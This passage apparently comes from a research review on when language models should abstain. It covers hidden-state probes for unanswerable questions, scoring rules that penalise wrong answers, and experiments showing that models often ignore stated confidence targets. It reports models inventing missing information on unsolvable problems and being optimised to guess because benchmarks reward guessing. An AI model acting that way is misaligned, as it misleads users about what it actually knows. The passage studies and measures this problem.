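Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) observed almost exactly this in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, which shares its main title with a different paper about images and text. They measured the ranking by the probability that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across six language models, probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, scored between 0.77 and 0.90. Probes transferred between SQuAD and mathematics problems with missing information scored between 0.38 and 0.94,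 depending on the model, direction of transfer and layer.

They then used probes, each trained only on other kinds of question, to make the model abstain when the estimated probability of no answer exceeded 0.5. With the probes, two models they examined closely abstained on 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and on none of the SQuAD questions. Within each dataset, the probes' estimates still usually ranked questions better than chance. Across all the single questions, the probes improved on the models' ordinary replies but did worse than a one-line instruction to abstain when necessary.

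Reasoning models also show a gap between their hidden states and their replies. Liu and colleagues, who had interrupted such models partway through unsolvable mathematics problems, also trained probes on the models' hidden states to tell solvable from unsolvable problems. One unsolvable problem was to evaluate an expression containing an undefined operation ⊗. By the end of the reasoning, the probes were more than 80% accurate for most of the five models. Yet the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems, although the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" in such cases. In the other responses, they either invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

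Liu and colleagues used the probe to decide when to intervene and encourage the model to abstain. For the model that had abstained least, the intervention raised the abstention rate from 17% to 61% and lowered accuracy on solvable problems from 62% to 61%. For the model that had abstained most, the abstention rate rose from 54% to 78% and accuracy fell from 67% to 65%.

### Stating a penalty in the question

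In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that better detection may not be enough because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined marked each answer as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under such scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Optimising a model for these tests therefore favours guessing.

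They propose adding a confidence target *t* to each question's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t).

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

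p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. The penalty therefore makes the stated target the best threshold.

With a *t* of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would correspond to a target of 0.67.)

| Probability of being correct | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
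| 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

A *t* of 0 removes the penalty and gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, while a *t* of 0.9 deducts 9 points for each mistake. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale, on which a correct answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering is then p − t.

In SQuAD 2.0, the builder sets the threshold afterwards, and an answer with only an 18% chance of being right can be worth giving. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with a stated threshold *t* of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the same answer has an expected score of 0.18 − 0.82 × 3, or −2.28. Their rule also rewards estimating whether the system's own answer is right, whereas SQuAD 2.0 rewards estimating whether the paragraph contains an answer.

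Their rule does not separate the two reasons for abstaining. In the example at the start of this section, the system should answer "I don't know" about both the treaty and the Fresno temperature, because neither span has a probability above 0.75. A test could separate the two reasons by grading "the paragraph does not say" as right or wrong and reserving "I don't know" for doubt. On such a test, if the no-answer probability for the treaty were 0.90 instead of 0.40, the system should state that the paragraph does not name the treaty.

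When the instructions state the target, one model can adapt to every value. A hidden penalty favors more cautious models the larger it is, so developers would have to agree on how cautious a model should be. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to state such targets, because a few separate tests for false answers would have little influence against the many that reward guessing. They also note that some national examinations have long stated a penalty for wrong answers.

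### Objections and tests

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the right penalty depends on the harm a mistake would cause, which varies between users and applications, so any value in a general benchmark is somewhat arbitrary. Their scoring also gives all wrong answers the same penalty and leaves out responses such as partly confident answers or requests for clarification.

A more practical objection is that a penalty gives a model a reason to be cautious but does not help it estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The model also has to apply the stated number. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under five scoring conditions and never abstained. In one condition, the penalty for a wrong answer was 25 points, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 96% confident. A model with 6% of its answers wrong would average 0.94 − 0.06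 × 25, or −0.56, which is worse than never answering. On harder science questions, some models did respond to the penalty. GPT-4o abstained on 21% of them when a wrong answer lost 100 points.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow the number or merely the suggestion that they may abstain. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models and 500 short factual questions without passages. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, while others added "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

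| Stated target | Scoring rule only | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, but raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost none. With only the rule, models abstained slightly less often at the higher target. Some models abstained on a question at one target but answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent if their confidence in the answer stayed the same. A high abstention rate therefore does not show that a model is following the stated threshold.

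Larger models may follow the target better. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more often as *t* rose. When *t* was 0.75 or 0.9, however, all four still scored lower than a system that never answered. GPT-4o also seems to have its own threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, without a stated target, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its estimated confidence was about 77%. In an earlier test that Moon reviews, it abstained on 47% of questions even when the prompt set the threshold at 10%.

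If the threshold is applied outside the model, the number of questions answered cannot increase as *t* rises. Moon had each model judge whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert that judgement into a probability, and returned the answer only if the probability exceeded *t*. This method answered 46% of questions at a *t* of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5 it clearly scored higher than the prompt with the added line. But as with the probes, a threshold that suited one dataset did not necessarily suit another. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on a different set, the result at 0.75 could be worse than never answering.

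By late 2026, researchers had begun to use stated targets in training as well as testing. Earlier methods used a fixed penalty, so each trained model suited only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains a model to adjust to the target in its instructions. It reports competitive calibration and fine control over the target, with little loss of general ability.

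Moon's smaller experiments show how such training can fail. A version of the open model OLMo 3 trained with targets of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, an easier target it had not trained on. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 90%. Training with four targets made the model answer fewer questions as *t* rose, but the request for a short reply still made it answer almost all of them.
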